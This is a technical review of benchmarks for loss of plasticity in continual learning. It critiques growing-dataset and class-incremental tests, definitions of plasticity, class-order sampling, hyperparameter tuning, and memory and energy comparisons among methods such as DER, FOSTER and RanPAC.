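Several things change at once in the growing CIFAR-100 test of Dohare and colleagues. The table follows from their settings.

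| Increment | Classes | Newest five classes' share of the test | Effect on total accuracy of a 20-point fall on the newest five | Updates, fresh network | Updates so far, incremental network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50% | −10 points | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | −5 points | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 10% | −2 points | 50,000 | 275,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 5% | −1 point | 100,000 | 1,050,000 |

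The fresh network controls for the growing difficulty and the growing training set, but not for the total amount of training. By the end, the incremental network has gone through the images of its first five classes 4,000 times, compared with 200 times for the fresh network. Some of the gap could therefore come from very long training on the same images rather than from the addition of new classes. One could test this by training a fresh network on all 100 classes for 1.05 million updates, resetting the learning rate to its high starting value 20 times.

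The longer training at each increment also makes slower learning harder to detect. Training for a fixed number of updates would reveal it, but a harder problem needs more updates even without lost plasticity, so comparison with a fresh network would again be essential.

The head also grows. Each new group of classes gets small random weights next to weights that have trained for many increments, and this mismatch might affect learning even if the feature extractor had lost no plasticity. Reinitialising the entire head at every increment separates this effect from lost plasticity in the feature extractor, and Dohare and colleagues included a network trained this way among their baselines.

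Finally, loss of plasticity accumulates over many tasks, but CIFAR-100 has only enough classes for 20 increments of five. ImageNet-1K has enough for 200. Because the network trains on all the old images at each increment, the number of updates grows roughly with the square of the number of increments. With the same settings, 200 increments would take about 100 million updates, nearly 100 times as many as the CIFAR-100 test.

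### Where the missing five points are

With all 100 classes available, the incremental network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one. A calculation that Dohare and colleagues do not make narrows down where the loss can be. Each class has 100 test images, so the newest five classes make up 500 of the 10,000 images. If the two networks did equally well on the other 9,500, the incremental network's total accuracy could be at most five points lower, and only if it got all 500 wrong and the fresh network got all 500 right.

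The real limit is lower. The network with continual backpropagation finished at 76.13% and never fell behind the fresh network. The fresh network's accuracy was therefore at about that level or below, and complete failure on five typical classes would have cost about 3.8 points. A five-point gap has to include classes that the network had learned before. (If the 5% is relative, the gap is itself about 3.8 points, and the newest classes could explain it only if the network got practically all of them wrong.)

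This fits the finding that a class's accuracy did not depend on when it was added. If the gap is spread evenly, the incremental network makes five more mistakes per class, and 475 of the 500 extra mistakes are on old classes. The test therefore showed that the network was worse at the whole 100-class problem. It is a poor measure of how well the network learned the last five classes, because even a 20-point drop in accuracy on them would have lowered the total by only one point.

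The incremental network's lower score probably comes from worse generalisation. Before the last increment, the network had already trained on 95% of the images for at least 200 epochs, so fitting them again should have been easy. Liu and Mou (2026) provide some indirect support in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, where a ResNet-18 with a weight penalty, the combination that Dohare and colleagues used, kept almost perfect training accuracy on sequences of random labels for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Training accuracy on the growing CIFAR-100 test would be direct evidence, but Dohare and colleagues report only test accuracy for it. If the incremental and fresh networks fitted their training images equally well, the entire gap would be in generalisation.

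### Tests in which every task is equally hard

Researchers sometimes use strict class-incremental scores to motivate claims about plasticity. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* compares 11 activation functions on CIFAR-100. With ordinary joint training, ReLU reached 72.1% and a variant with a random slope for negative inputs reached 73.7%. In the class-incremental version, they reached 24.4% and 33.0%. The wider gap shows that the choice of function matters more when classes arrive in groups. But forgetting and recency bias also lower class-incremental scores, so the variant's lead doesn't show that it learned new classes better. The paper also includes five task sequences in which forgetting and recency bias don't affect the scores. Such tests usually keep the difficulty constant, so a network that preserves its plasticity should do as well on the last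 task as on the first.

Dohare and colleagues introduced Continual ImageNet, in which each task is to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs, so the tasks do not run out. Each task has 1,200 training images and 200 test images, all shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. A small convolutional network trains on each task for 250 epochs in batches of 100, for a total of 3,000 updates per task.

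The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about six million updates, its accuracy was close to or below a linear network's, depending on the learning rate. The decline cannot come from growing difficulty, a growing dataset or a growing head, and there are no old classes to compete with the new ones. With a weight penalty, the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

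In this test, Dohare and colleagues reset the head, the weights of the two outputs, to zero at each change of task. They admit that this is not ideal for studying plasticity, because it gives the network information about when the task changes, and they avoid it in their other experiments. The reset also removes any damage to the head before each task, so the test measures only what has happened to the earlier layers. The linear network consists entirely of a head, so each reset restarts it completely. Its accuracy therefore stays level, which makes it a convenient baseline but not an example of continual learning.

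Test accuracy on Continual ImageNet still depends on both trainability and generalisation. A linear network has 3,072 inputs and only 1,200 training images, so it can usually fit them all. The deep network's test accuracy falling to the linear network's level therefore doesn't show that the deep network had trouble fitting its training images.

Final accuracy can also hide slower learning. After 5,000 tasks, continual backpropagation was only slightly more accurate than a fully reinitialised network, but it reached its best accuracy in ten epochs, while the reinitialised network took about 125.

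#### Permuted pixels

The permuted-input test uses the same ten digits in every task but scrambles the pixels of all the images in a new fixed way for each task. A fully connected network's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so every scrambled version is equally hard. Dohare and colleagues ran up to 800 such tasks, with 60,000 MNIST images in each. The network went through each task's images once, with no signal when the task changed, and its score was the share of images it classified correctly during training.

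Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Networks with 100 units per layer lost the most, but even those with 10,000 lost some. Accuracy declined whether the scrambling changed every 10,000, 100,000 or one million images. The head keeps the same ten outputs and needs no reset. The drawbacks are that the images are unnatural and convolutional layers are useless on them. Earlier tasks also provide little that could speed up learning on later ones, so the test can hardly show the benefits of experience.

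Scoring a network during training also counts the large, unavoidable error that follows each change of task. The average can therefore get worse even if the network ends every task with the same error. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) points out this problem and measures error at the end of each task instead. However, an end-of-task score misses the kind of slow learning that the epoch counts in Continual ImageNet revealed.

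#### Random labels

In random-label memorisation, each image gets a random label, and the labels change with every task. Nothing about an image predicts its label, so the network can only memorise. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) therefore reports training accuracy for this test. It reports accuracy on held-out images for permuted pixels and for a test that swaps the names of the CIFAR-100 classes.

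Random labels are the purest test of trainability. In Liu and Mou's experiments, a four-layer network without any protection fell from 100% training accuracy on MNIST to random guessing after 50 tasks. A four-layer network that learned 100 versions of a dataset of handwritten characters, each with its pixels permuted, lost only about 10% of its test accuracy. Liu and Mou suggest that the permuted task lets the network reuse features. The random-label test doesn't measure whether a classifier can recognise a new photograph of a known class, so a method that does well on it may still generalise poorly.

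### Sudden and gradual change

Most of these tests replace the whole task at once. To see how much this suddenness matters, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They changed between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, with the same total number of changes in every run. Changing all the labels together caused the most severe loss of plasticity, while changing 1% at a time caused almost none.

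Liu and Mou obtained a similar result by blending each task into the next. Networks kept nearly perfect accuracy when the blend changed in steps of 2%, while sudden changes caused a sharp drop after about 20 tasks on random MNIST labels. They argue that the usual benchmarks may exaggerate the problem, since change outside the laboratory is rarely sudden. For example, a word's new meanings coexist with its old ones for a time.

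Gradual change can also harm learning. Dohare and colleagues ran a regression test in which the inputs changed slowly, through occasional flips of a single bit, and networks with ReLU units still ended up no better than a linear model. The networks had only five hidden units and had to learn a far more complex function, so they needed to keep readjusting even to small changes.

The growing CIFAR-100 test changes the data relatively gradually, because the old images stay and the new ones make up a shrinking share. The strict class-incremental benchmark is much more abrupt, since each step replaces every image except any stored exemplars. The more gradual change may be one reason the growing test produced a gap of only about five points, while random labels reduced networks to chance accuracy.

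### Competing definitions of lost plasticity

Researchers disagree about what the loss of plasticity is, so they also disagree about which test demonstrates it. For Lewandowski and colleagues, it is a rise in the error at the end of each task over a sequence of equally difficult tasks. Lyle and colleagues say that a network has lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a general version that covers several earlier definitions:

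C = loss of the trained network on task T − loss of a fresh network on task T

Both networks train on task T with the same optimiser and budget before the comparison. The formula doesn't specify whether the loss is on training data or unseen data, so it can describe either a failure to fit or a failure to generalise.

*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* instead measures the share of its loss that a network removes in k updates:

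gain = (loss before − loss after k updates) / loss before

Rosseau and colleagues use a similar share but first subtract the lowest loss the architecture could reach, so that they don't attribute loss caused by the network's limited size to its training history.

These definitions can disagree about the same network. Suppose a fresh network starts a task with a loss of 2.3, an experienced one starts with a loss of 1.0, and both reach 0.2 within the budget. Klein and colleagues' formula gives a C of zero, meaning the experienced network has lost no plasticity. The experienced network is less plastic if we measure the share of loss removed, which is 0.80 compared with 0.91 for the fresh network. It will probably look better than the fresh network if we average the loss over the whole task, because it started lower.

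| Source | A network has lost plasticity if | Test this calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Lewandowski and colleagues | its error at the end of each task keeps rising | a long sequence of equally hard tasks |
| Lyle and colleagues | it optimises its objective less effectively than a random initialisation | training loss on a new task, beside a fresh network's |
| Klein and colleagues | it finishes the latest task with a higher loss than a fresh network | any sequence, with a fresh network trained on the last task |
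| *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* | it removes only a small share of its loss in k updates | loss before and after a short period of training |
| Han and colleagues | its weights are a poor starting point for new data | continued training on new data, beside a network trained from scratch |

The growing CIFAR-100 test does not meet Lewandowski and colleagues' condition because its tasks get harder, but it fits Klein and colleagues' definition if each step includes a fresh network for comparison. A standard class-incremental benchmark satisfies neither the condition nor the definition. Its test also gets harder, and its reference model, if it has one, usually trains on more data than the incremental network.

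Researchers also disagree about whether the loss of plasticity is permanent. Dohare and colleagues describe networks as losing their diversity irreversibly. Lyle and colleagues point out that a network can enter a region where learning is slow and later leave it, and their definition of lost plasticity includes such temporary declines. Lewandowski and colleagues note that a network may need more updates than the fixed budget allows. Training both the old and the fresh network for longer on the same task would show whether the old one catches up.

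Internal measurements cannot replace such a test. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* describes a deliberately artificial network whose features have nearly the highest possible rank, but which cannot reduce its loss on a particular task at any learning rate because the task depends on exactly the direction the features lack. On the same task, a sufficiently wide random network removes almost all of the loss in a single step with high probability. Rank depends only on the inputs and the weights, so a high rank does not show that the features can fit the labels.

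### The case for growing datasets

Han and colleagues defend tests that keep the old data because most large pre-trained models and robots train on growing datasets whose earlier parts remain available. They think forgetting is the main worry only when past data are gone. Otherwise, the practical question is whether continuing from the old weights is better than starting again, and a test that compares the network with a fresh one as the dataset grows measures this directly.

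Ash and Adams give the example of a social media company that receives millions of new items every day and needs an up-to-date model. Such a company will not care whether a lower score comes from reduced trainability or reduced generalisation, because its users get worse predictions either way.

Dohare and colleagues add that the growing test can show the benefits of experience, which their permuted-digits test cannot. Earlier learning usually helps over the first few tasks, so they do not expect methods that preserve plasticity to improve ordinary fine-tuning much.

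These are good arguments for using growing datasets to decide whether to retrain, but weaker ones for adding the data class by class. Ash and Adams found a widening gap without any new classes, so a growing-class test alone cannot show how much of its gap comes from new classes and how much from new data. Han and colleagues used both random and class-incremental splits. An experiment could separate the effect of new classes from that of new data by giving the same network the same number of images at each step, once with the classes mixed and once with them in groups, and comparing each version with a fresh network.

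## How far do class order, tuning and compute change the results?

Most of the comparisons so far used one or a few class orders, training settings that the experimenters picked, and whatever memory and computation each method needed. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two methods.

### All 90 orders of six classes

A hundred classes can stand in line in 100! ways, but the order within a task makes no difference. With N classes in K tasks of M classes each, the number of distinct sequences is therefore

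N! / (M!)^K

Six classes split into three tasks of two can be arranged in 720 / 8 = 90 sequences, ignoring the order of classes within a task. For 100 classes in ten tasks of ten, the number is 100! / (10!)¹⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁹². Papers usually run three to five of these sequences.

In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose six classes so that they could run every order. They trained about a dozen methods on all 90 sequences from each of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, and compared the results with those from three common random seeds (0, 42 and 1993). The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent. The last column is for their own protocol, EDGE, which also uses three orders.

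| Method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | Three EDGE orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P (pre-trained) | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| Hide-Prompt (pre-trained) | 72.5–91.2 | 79.7–90.7 | 73.0–90.8 |
| RanPAC (pre-trained) | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| DER (from scratch) | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (from scratch) | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |

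Lai and colleagues reported a gap of up to 20 points between the easiest and hardest class orders for their main example, Hide-Prompt, which trains prompts as L2P does. Other gaps were larger. The accuracy of CODA-Prompt, a similar method, ranged from 18.7% to 57.8% on ImageNet-R. When estimated from three random orders, elastic weight consolidation's worst case was above DER's, but its true worst case was below. RanPAC's results hardly varied, presumably because it calculates its head from stored sums, so class order affects it only through the first task.

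Six classes exaggerate the effect, since a single awkward pair makes up a third of the test. On the full CIFAR-100, L2P's accuracy varied by three points across the EDGE orders, from 81.7% to 84.6%. On the 200 bird species of CUB-200, it varied by 16 points, from 59.8% to 76.0%, while three random orders differed by 2.4 points. Running the same order several times would measure the variation from random initialisation.

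### Building an easy order and a hard one

EDGE looks for the extremes on purpose. It passes the class names through CLIP's text encoder and measures the similarity of every pair of names as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then scores a sequence by how similar neighbouring tasks are:

S = K / ((K−1)N) × Σ (similarities between every class in task i and every class in task i+1)

To build the hard order, EDGE groups similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task and then arranges the tasks so that S is as low as possible. The easy order spreads similar classes over different tasks to make S as high as possible. The third order is random. Building a hard order for 100 classes takes about half a second.

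Lai and colleagues reason that dissimilar neighbouring tasks cause more forgetting because they force larger changes in the weights. One could also expect the opposite, because a network that is never trained on apples and pears together cannot learn to tell them apart. In the 90-order experiment, accuracy rose with S for most methods but not all.

The study measured how well three orders represent all 90 by fitting a normal distribution to the three results and calculating its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution. This is the average number of accuracy points the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. EDGE was closer than random sampling in 19 of 23 combinations of method and dataset, tied in three and was slightly worse in one (L2P on ImageNet-R). For Hide-Prompt on CIFAR-100, the distance was 3.9 points with random sampling and 1.4 with EDGE.

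CUB-200 has too many possible class orders to run them all, so Lai and colleagues ran L2P on 600 random ones. Six scored below EDGE's hard order (58.5%), and none scored above its easy one (72.3%). EDGE's hard order was therefore in the worst 1%, and finding it took one quick calculation. Three random orders would have only a 3% chance of including one that bad, and you would need 299 for a 95% chance.

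EDGE is less suitable for estimating the typical spread. If the 600 results are roughly normally distributed, the 13.8-point gap between the hard and easy orders covers a little over five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 2.6 points. But any three numbers that span 13.8 points have a standard deviation of at least 5.6. EDGE's reported "±" is therefore about twice as large as it should be here, while the "±" from three random orders tends to be too small. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, as in Lai and colleagues' formula for the usual practice, underestimates the variance by a third on average.

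Class names may also be a poor guide to which classes look alike. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, similarities between names had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with similarities between images. The correlation rose to 0.65 after a language model expanded each name into a short visual description.

### Would random sampling take 20,000 orders?

Lai and colleagues call random sampling fundamentally impractical. They prove that the average over L random orders lies within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if L is at least about

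ln(2|Ω| / δ) / (2ε²)

where |Ω| is the number of possible sequences. For 100 classes in ten tasks, a tolerance of 0.1 (ten accuracy points) and 95% confidence, they arrive at about 20,000 orders.

This number is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof shows where the excess comes from. It bounds the probability that the average of the sample is off by more than ε, and then requires that probability to be below δ/|Ω| instead of δ. Such a step, a union bound, makes sense when a great many statements must all hold at once. Here there is only one, about one average. Without the step, the condition is Hoeffding's inequality:

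L ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4

That is 185 orders, and the number of possible sequences no longer matters, just as the size of a country hardly affects how many people a pollster has to ask. (Their figure is also too high on its own terms. It uses an approximation that leaves out the division by (10!)¹⁰, and the exact count gives about 10,800.)

Even 185 orders is a pessimistic estimate, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. With a standard deviation of 2.6 points, as estimated above for L2P on CUB-200, about 26 random orders would be enough to estimate the average to within one point.

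A second theorem is supposed to show that adding a known easy and a known hard order cuts the requirement to about 50. But the example assumes that these two extremes are ten points apart, in which case every order is already within ten points of the average and a single run would meet the tolerance.

The paper's own data also weaken the claim. In the 90-order experiment, five or six random orders described the distribution as well as three EDGE orders did, and the two approaches converged at between 10 and 20 orders. Random orders are therefore suitable for estimating the average and the spread, and an EDGE order for estimating the worst case. The worst case also matters when the order in which classes arrive can't be controlled, as with a self-driving car.

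### Tuning on the sequence that is later scored

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Experimenters usually train on the whole sequence with many settings, keep the best, and report its score on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that this requires the data of all the tasks in advance, which class-incremental learning rules out. It also favors settings that happen to suit one dataset. They add that many well-known papers tuned directly on the test data.

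Their alternative has two phases, which use different datasets but the same number of tasks and classes per task. In the tuning phase, they draw 30 random hyperparameter settings for a method and run each on five class orders. They then run the setting with the best combination of final and average incremental accuracy on five class orders of the second dataset, and judge the method only on that second score. Evaluating one method in one scenario takes 150 training runs for tuning and five for the evaluation phase, and the whole study took more than 8,000 runs.

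The next table shows results for ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, with 2,000 exemplars and no pre-training. The two datasets each have 100 classes, with none in common. WA rescales the head weights of the new classes, FOSTER trains a new network for each task and then compresses it and the old network into one, and MEMO duplicates only the later layers. Years are publication years, and figures are percentages.

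| Method | Average incremental accuracy, tuning dataset | Average incremental accuracy, new dataset | Final accuracy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiC (2019) | 67.3 | 71.8 | 58.8 |
| WA (2020) | 69.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| POD (2020) | 68.7 | 71.8 | 57.5 |
| DER (2021) | 72.9 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 72.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| MEMO (2023) | 71.3 | 71.4 | 61.9 |

The second dataset is evidently easier, so only the comparison between methods matters. FOSTER led WA by 2.5 points on the data used for tuning but trailed it by 4.5 on the new data. MEMO also fell behind the three oldest methods. Cha and Cho conclude that the newer methods are significantly worse in unseen scenarios, but this holds only for average incremental accuracy. FOSTER and MEMO stayed ahead of the three older methods in final accuracy.

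FOSTER and MEMO more clearly lost the slight lead over DER that their papers had reported. Cha and Cho could not reproduce it even on the tuning dataset, and on the new dataset DER was 5.8 points ahead of MEMO and 8.7 ahead of FOSTER. In one of the other scenarios, FOSTER beat DER by half a point.

The results of pre-trained methods depended even more on which dataset was used for tuning. EASE was one of the best methods on CUB-200, but with the settings chosen there it finished at 62.0% on ImageNet-R in ten tasks, below L2P (71.9%), ADAM (72.7%, an older method unrelated to the optimiser) and RanPAC (79.6%). When the tuning used half of the ImageNet-R classes and the test used the other half, EASE reached 78.3%, second only to RanPAC.

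RanPAC usually came first, but it sometimes failed badly. On ImageNet-A in 20 tasks, it reached 63.0% with settings tuned on CUB-200, and 38.5% with settings tuned on ImageNet-R. The lower result had a standard deviation of 31 points over five class orders, so some of the runs must have collapsed. Lai and colleagues found the same method almost unaffected by class order, so its stability depended on its settings as well as the method itself.

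The protocol is also biased against methods that work well only in a narrow range of settings. Thirty random draws have a 79% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of settings, however many settings there are, but for these methods a setting in the best 5% can still perform well below the best one. Cha and Cho list eight hyperparameters to search for DER and 13 for FOSTER, so a longer search might have helped FOSTER more. That is a fair reason for a user with little computation to spare to prefer DER, but a weaker reason to say that FOSTER learns less well.

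### Giving every method the same memory

When Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same amount of memory on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, DER lost most of its lead over iCaRL, and the rest of the ranking changed too. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Usual comparison (2,000 exemplars each) | Equal memory | Exemplars at equal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 41.0 | 55.6 | 7,431 |
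| iCaRL | 49.5 | 58.5 | 7,431 |
| BiC | 50.8 | 59.6 | 7,431 |
| WA | 52.3 | 59.3 | 7,431 |
| FOSTER | 53.2 | 59.4 | 7,431 |
| MEMO | 58.5 | 62.0 | 3,312 |
| DER | 58.6 | 60.3 | 2,000 |

The gap between the best and the worst of these seven fell from 17.6 points to 6.4. MEMO overtook DER, as did FOSTER in average incremental accuracy. BiC, WA and FOSTER are within 0.4 points of one another, too close to rank on the single class order that this comparison uses. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, iCaRL's results varied by five points across three random class orders of CIFAR-100.

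How methods rank depends on how much memory they are allowed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison at several memory budgets, from the size of one network up to the amount DER needs. Storing images worked better than adding networks at small budgets and worse at large ones. The paper therefore recommends reporting the area under the curve of accuracy against memory. When this area was computed from final accuracy, FOSTER and MEMO tied for first on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, and MEMO and DER led on ImageNet-100 with half the classes learned first.

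Methods that use the same amount of memory can still need different amounts of computation. With 7,431 exemplars, the last task has about 12,400 training images instead of 7,000, so each epoch has 78% more updates. By that task, DER passes every image through ten networks.

### Energy and training time

Chavan, Koch and colleagues, in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios*, connected a power meter to a computer with one graphics card and trained a ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The first task had ten classes, and each of the 18 later tasks added five. Every incremental method kept 2,000 exemplars. The last row is for a network retrained from scratch on all the data at every step.

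| Method | Average incremental accuracy (%) | Energy (kWh) | Time (hours) | Weights at the end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD | 68.6 | 6.9 | 55 | 11.7 |
| FOSTER | 69.8 | 6.1 | 74 | 22.1 |
| POD with AANet | 71.1 | 21.3 | 180 | 13.1 |
| DER | 72.4 | 15.1 | 120 | 213.1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 83.7 | 33.3 | 261 | 11.2 |

DER used 2.2 times as much energy as POD and was 3.8 points more accurate. Retraining used 2.2 times as much energy as DER and was another 11.3 points more accurate. DER was the most accurate incremental method here, but FOSTER came within 2.6 points of it with 40% of the energy.

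Incremental learning does not always save energy. Chavan and colleagues also tested it on InVar-100, their own dataset of 20,800 photographs of industrial parts, with up to 8,000 exemplars and 13 tasks after the first. POD with AANet used 23.2 kWh, more than the 17.5 kWh for retraining from scratch, and its final accuracy was 81.4%, against 90.9% for retraining. DER used only 14% less energy than retraining. The exemplar memory was large enough that the methods still trained on all the old images in the early tasks.

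Combining incremental learning with retraining can work better. In a simulated 26-week project, retraining DER once at the halfway point cut its total computation by 24%, because a single network replaced the accumulated ones, and also raised its average accuracy.

Chavan and colleagues measured computation but did not equalise it, which would mean giving every method the same number of updates, or the same energy, for each task. The amount of training could differ greatly between methods. In the ten-task ImageNet scenario of Cha and Cho, the best settings trained POD for 30 epochs on each task after the first and iCaRL for 200. With batches of 64, this is about 7,000 updates per task for POD and 47,000 for iCaRL. A method that learns slowly can still reach high accuracy if it trains for long enough, so the two methods' accuracies on new classes are not comparable as measures of plasticity.

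### Comparing the plasticity of two methods

Chavan and colleagues sort their methods into "plastic" and "rigid", although none of these studies set out to compare plasticity. They call POD plastic because it did better on new classes than on old ones, and they call DER rigid. But the same experiments showed that POD predicted newer classes with too much confidence, which is recency bias. In Kim and Han's test with a retrained head, DER's features improved after the first task and POD's did not. This test measures more directly whether a network learns new features, and by that measure DER is the plastic method and POD the rigid one.

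Class order affects plasticity scores because a hard EDGE order fills each task with classes that look alike, which would make every new task harder even for a fresh network. Comparing two methods therefore requires running both on the same orders and taking the difference between their scores on each one. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations of those differences on either side of their average with three orders, and about 0.7 with ten. If the standard deviation is two points, a lead must be about five points to be established with three orders, but only about a point and a half with ten.

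Some published differences are large, such as the gap in new-task accuracy between Lu and colleagues' wide and standard networks, or the much larger one between PASS++ and SSRE on the last five classes. For these results, tuning and recency bias are the greater concerns.

Tuning matters so much because most hyperparameters move a method along the trade-off between stability and plasticity. For example, a stronger penalty on changes to the model reduces both forgetting and new-task accuracy. Tuning for final accuracy selects one point on each method's trade-off curve, so two methods with the same curve may appear to differ in plasticity. Running each method at several penalty strengths and comparing new-task accuracy at equal forgetting would be more informative.

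A reader could trust a claim that one method is more plastic than another if the report gave:

- the difference on each of about ten shared random orders, and on one hard order separately;
- the dataset used for tuning, which should not be the one scored, and the number of settings tried for each method;
- the total memory in bytes, including stored networks, and the number of updates and the energy per task;
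- accuracy on the newest classes with only those classes to choose from, next to that of a fresh network with the same settings and number of updates.

With 150 tuning runs and ten final runs for each method, comparing POD with DER would use about 3,500 kWh at the rates that Chavan and colleagues measured, not counting any fresh networks. Cha and Cho name the amount of computation as a limitation of their protocol and would like to see protocols that need less. Researchers can avoid most of it by tuning on fewer orders or a smaller dataset, as long as they do the same for every method. They can also publish the number of settings they tried, which takes no extra computation.
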